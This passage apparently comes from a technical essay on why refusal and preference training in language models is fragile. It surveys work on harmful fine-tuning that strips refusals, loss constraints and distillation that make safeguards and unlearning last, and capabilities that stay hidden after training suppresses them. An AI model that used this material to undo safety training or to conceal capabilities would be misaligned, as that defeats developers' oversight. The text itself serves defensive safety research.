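*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that the effects of training may be less shallow than refusals alone indicate. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers, and found that a linear classifier could detect the harm from the model's activations at that marker. The signal became clearer as the answer went on, and was much weaker in the answer's ordinary tokens. So a model can represent that its own answer is harmful well past the point where its refusals usually fail, even though it doesn't normally act on that information.

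#### Two ways to make refusals last

Qi and colleagues first tried to extend the refusals deeper into the response. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests and, half the time, placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This taught the model to stop and refuse even after starting a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations after the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

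Qi and colleagues' other remedy changes the loss used in the later fine-tuning. The new loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by 2σ(−*βg*), where *g* is the amount by which that fine-tuning has raised the token's log-probability, σ is the logistic function, and a larger *β* means a tighter limit. They set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. If *g* is 2, the multiplier is 0.04 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.90 for the later ones, so the opening soon stops changing while the rest of the answer can adapt.

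The table shows how often the model answered harmful requests after different kinds of further training. It initially answered 1.5% of them. "Warm-up" means the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

| Data in later training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with warm-up | Ordinary training of the model that had learned to recover | Limited change to first tokens, with warm-up |
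|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

On harmless data, a warm-up alone protected the refusals almost as well as the special loss did. On dialogue summaries, the special loss without a warm-up did not help, leaving the rate at 23.1%. Much of the damage from harmless data therefore seems to come from a few overly large early updates.

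Qi and colleagues suggest how this might happen. The chat model assigns high probability to opening its helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new training examples go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, and the resulting updates may also disturb the openings of refusals. After only ten steps of training on summaries, the model's rate of harmful answers had reached 22.1%. A preference can evidently weaken without training that favours the rejected behaviour.

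With harmful data, however, a warm-up made no difference, and learning to recover from a bad start gave only partial protection. The special loss worked much better, though its effect depended on which tokens it limited. With *β* at 0.1 for every token, the harmful rate after training on harmful answers was 86.2%. With *β* at 2 for every token, the rate was 0.5%, but the model learned new tasks less well. It scored 92.6% on database queries, compared with 99.1% after ordinary training, and only 2.1% on maths problems, compared with 41.7%. Limiting mainly the first tokens raised the maths score to 37.4%.

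But the special loss protects a model only if whoever trains it next uses it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require this, though nobody can once the weights are public.

### Trying to remove the old behaviour for good

If surviving machinery makes preferences fragile, removing it should make them last longer. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, tried to erase toxicity from GPT-2 medium's weights without any training. They passed pairs of toxic and non-toxic text through the model and took the difference between the activations for each pair. After subtracting the direction associated with very common words, they found the two directions, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, that best captured the remaining differences. They then changed each value vector in the later layers to

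*v*<sub>new</sub> = *v* − (*v* · *u*<sub>1</sub>) *u*<sub>1</sub> − (*v* · *u*<sub>2</sub>) *u*<sub>2</sub>.

After the edit, no neuron in those layers can write along either direction, whatever the input, so the edit removes that one narrow effect rather than only weakening it.

It lowered the toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO lowered toxicity only to 36.4% but left perplexity almost unchanged. This DPO run used 2,000 pairs, about a third as many as GPT-2 medium had trained on in the earlier toxicity experiment. More than half of the toxicity remained after the erasure, presumably because attention heads, earlier layers and other directions also contribute to it. When Uppaal and colleagues didn't protect the common-word direction, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

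The word "robust" in the paper's title refers to mislabelled data. With the labels swapped in half of the pairs, the edited model's toxicity was 28.2%, while the DPO model's rose to 51.4%. This test doesn't measure whether the edit survives further training, and there is reason to doubt that it would for long. The edit doesn't change the keys, so the neurons still fire in the same contexts, like the neuron with the erased value in the earlier example. Retraining would only have to restore two directions in each layer's value vectors.

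#### Copying behaviour into a new network

The best-controlled test of relearning comes from work on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on only the English text, so it never learned Korean.

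Next, they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They trained a randomly initialized network to do the same. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning.

| Model | Had it learned Korean before? | Outputs before retraining | How fast it learned Korean |
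|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No | Its own | Slowly |
| New network trained to match the oracle | No | Nearly the same as the oracle's | About as slowly as the oracle |
| Bilingual model trained to match the oracle | Yes | Nearly the same as the oracle's | Much faster |

The three models behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference must have come from something in the bilingual model's weights that didn't show in its outputs. General language skill can't explain it, since all the models had either learned English or learned to imitate a model that had. An arithmetic experiment, in which the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

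The faster relearning is strong evidence that training on outputs can hide a capability without removing it, even when the outputs match those of a model that never had the capability. Preference fine-tuning also trains on outputs, usually with a much less demanding target. But the result doesn't show which parts of the network made relearning faster, and knowing a whole language involves far more than preferring one kind of response to another.

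Lee, Foote and colleagues then used the finding to make unlearning last. They suppressed the unwanted skill with one of three existing methods, then trained a new network to copy the resulting model, a process called distillation. The new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. In arithmetic, distillation helped less when the original suppression was poorer. The weaker method had left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

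However, training a new network takes a lot of compute. A version that needs less compute damages the old network instead, by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise, and then repairs it by distillation. More damage slows relearning but increases the compute needed for repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

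Lee, Foote and colleagues didn't test preferences such as politeness or faithfulness to a document, but developers could apply their method to these by distilling a DPO-trained model into a new network. If the original model bypasses an opposing mechanism on all the distillation data, nothing in the training would recreate that mechanism, so the new network should be harder to return to the earlier behaviour. But if the mechanism still lowers the preferred response's probability on some of that data, the new network would learn to lower it too.

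#### Never learning the behaviour

Filtering the pre-training data avoids the need to remove anything later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering makes the safeguards of open-weight language models resistant to tampering. The relearning experiments are consistent with this, since control models that had never seen Korean or story twists learned them more slowly than other models relearned them.

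The control for the story experiment learned more slowly, but after 3,000 steps it was writing twists 81% of the time, at least as often as four of the six models that had written them before. Filtering also requires someone to identify the unwanted material across the whole pre-training set. Lee, Foote and colleagues consider this impractical at the necessary scale, and Ji and colleagues call filtering effective but not cost-effective.

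For many preferences, it isn't clear which training data to filter out. A developer could remove most documents about a dangerous technique, but rude replies, flattery and confident mistakes occur in almost every kind of text. A model must also be trained on some examples of them to recognise them or to write realistic dialogue.

### Whether surviving opposition is the cause

The bilingual experiment shows that hidden traces in a model's weights can speed up relearning, and the counting experiment links the quick recovery of an old skill to a small override on it. Neither experiment involved preference training. Ji and colleagues and Qi and colleagues studied models closer to the ones people use, but they measured outputs and didn't look for opposing components. None of these studies measured both how much opposition remained in a preference-trained model and how fast its preference decayed.

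Another possible explanation is that the weights only had to move a short distance. In the earlier toxicity experiment, DPO changed GPT-2 medium through about 1,500 very small updates. Training with a learning rate twenty times higher could cover the same distance in about 75. A fast return would then reflect how small the original change was, even if it relied on entirely different components.

The toxicity results make this plausible. Yang and colleagues usually reduced toxicity more than DPO did by slightly changing the activations of selected neurons. The reductions were similar when they selected neurons for weak firing instead of alignment with the toxicity probe. If many different sets of small changes can suppress a behaviour, many different sets can probably restore it, including some that don't involve the components that originally opposed the preference.

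It is also hard to separate how far a model's weights have moved from whether its mechanisms survive, because a model that stays close to its starting weights normally keeps most of its mechanisms. The same problem applies to the noise method, which slows relearning by damaging the whole network and doesn't require identifying the mechanism responsible. It could work by destroying that mechanism or just by moving the weights a long way.

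Another explanation is that the model has the necessary skills for unrelated reasons. Any model that can write an argument between two film characters can produce an insult, so a few examples might be enough to teach it to insult users, even if it never tended to before. The right control for a preference is a model that has the same vocabulary and general skills but never had the tendency. Such a model is much harder to create than one that has never seen Korean.

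Researchers could train one base model with DPO several times, using different settings, and select versions with similar preference margins but different amounts of remaining opposition. They would then give each version the same further training and check whether those with more opposition lost the preference sooner, after controlling for how far DPO had moved their weights. A correlation would suggest that remaining opposition makes a preference easier to lose, but the settings that leave more opposition might also make a model fragile for some other reason.

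In a stronger test, researchers could switch off the components that still oppose the preference before further training begins and keep them off throughout. As a control, they could do the same to an equal number of other components whose loss affects general performance by a similar amount. If the surviving opposition causes the old behaviour to return, the preference should last longer with the opposing components off than with the control components off. If it disappears just as quickly, the rest of the network must be enough to bring the old behaviour back.

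Researchers could also check which components are responsible once the old behaviour has returned. In the invented model with support of 2 and opposition of 3, the margin before preference training was −1. If retraining brings the margin back to −1 by reviving the original opposing component, switching that component off should raise the margin to +2. If the margin stays at −1, another mechanism is producing the rejected response.
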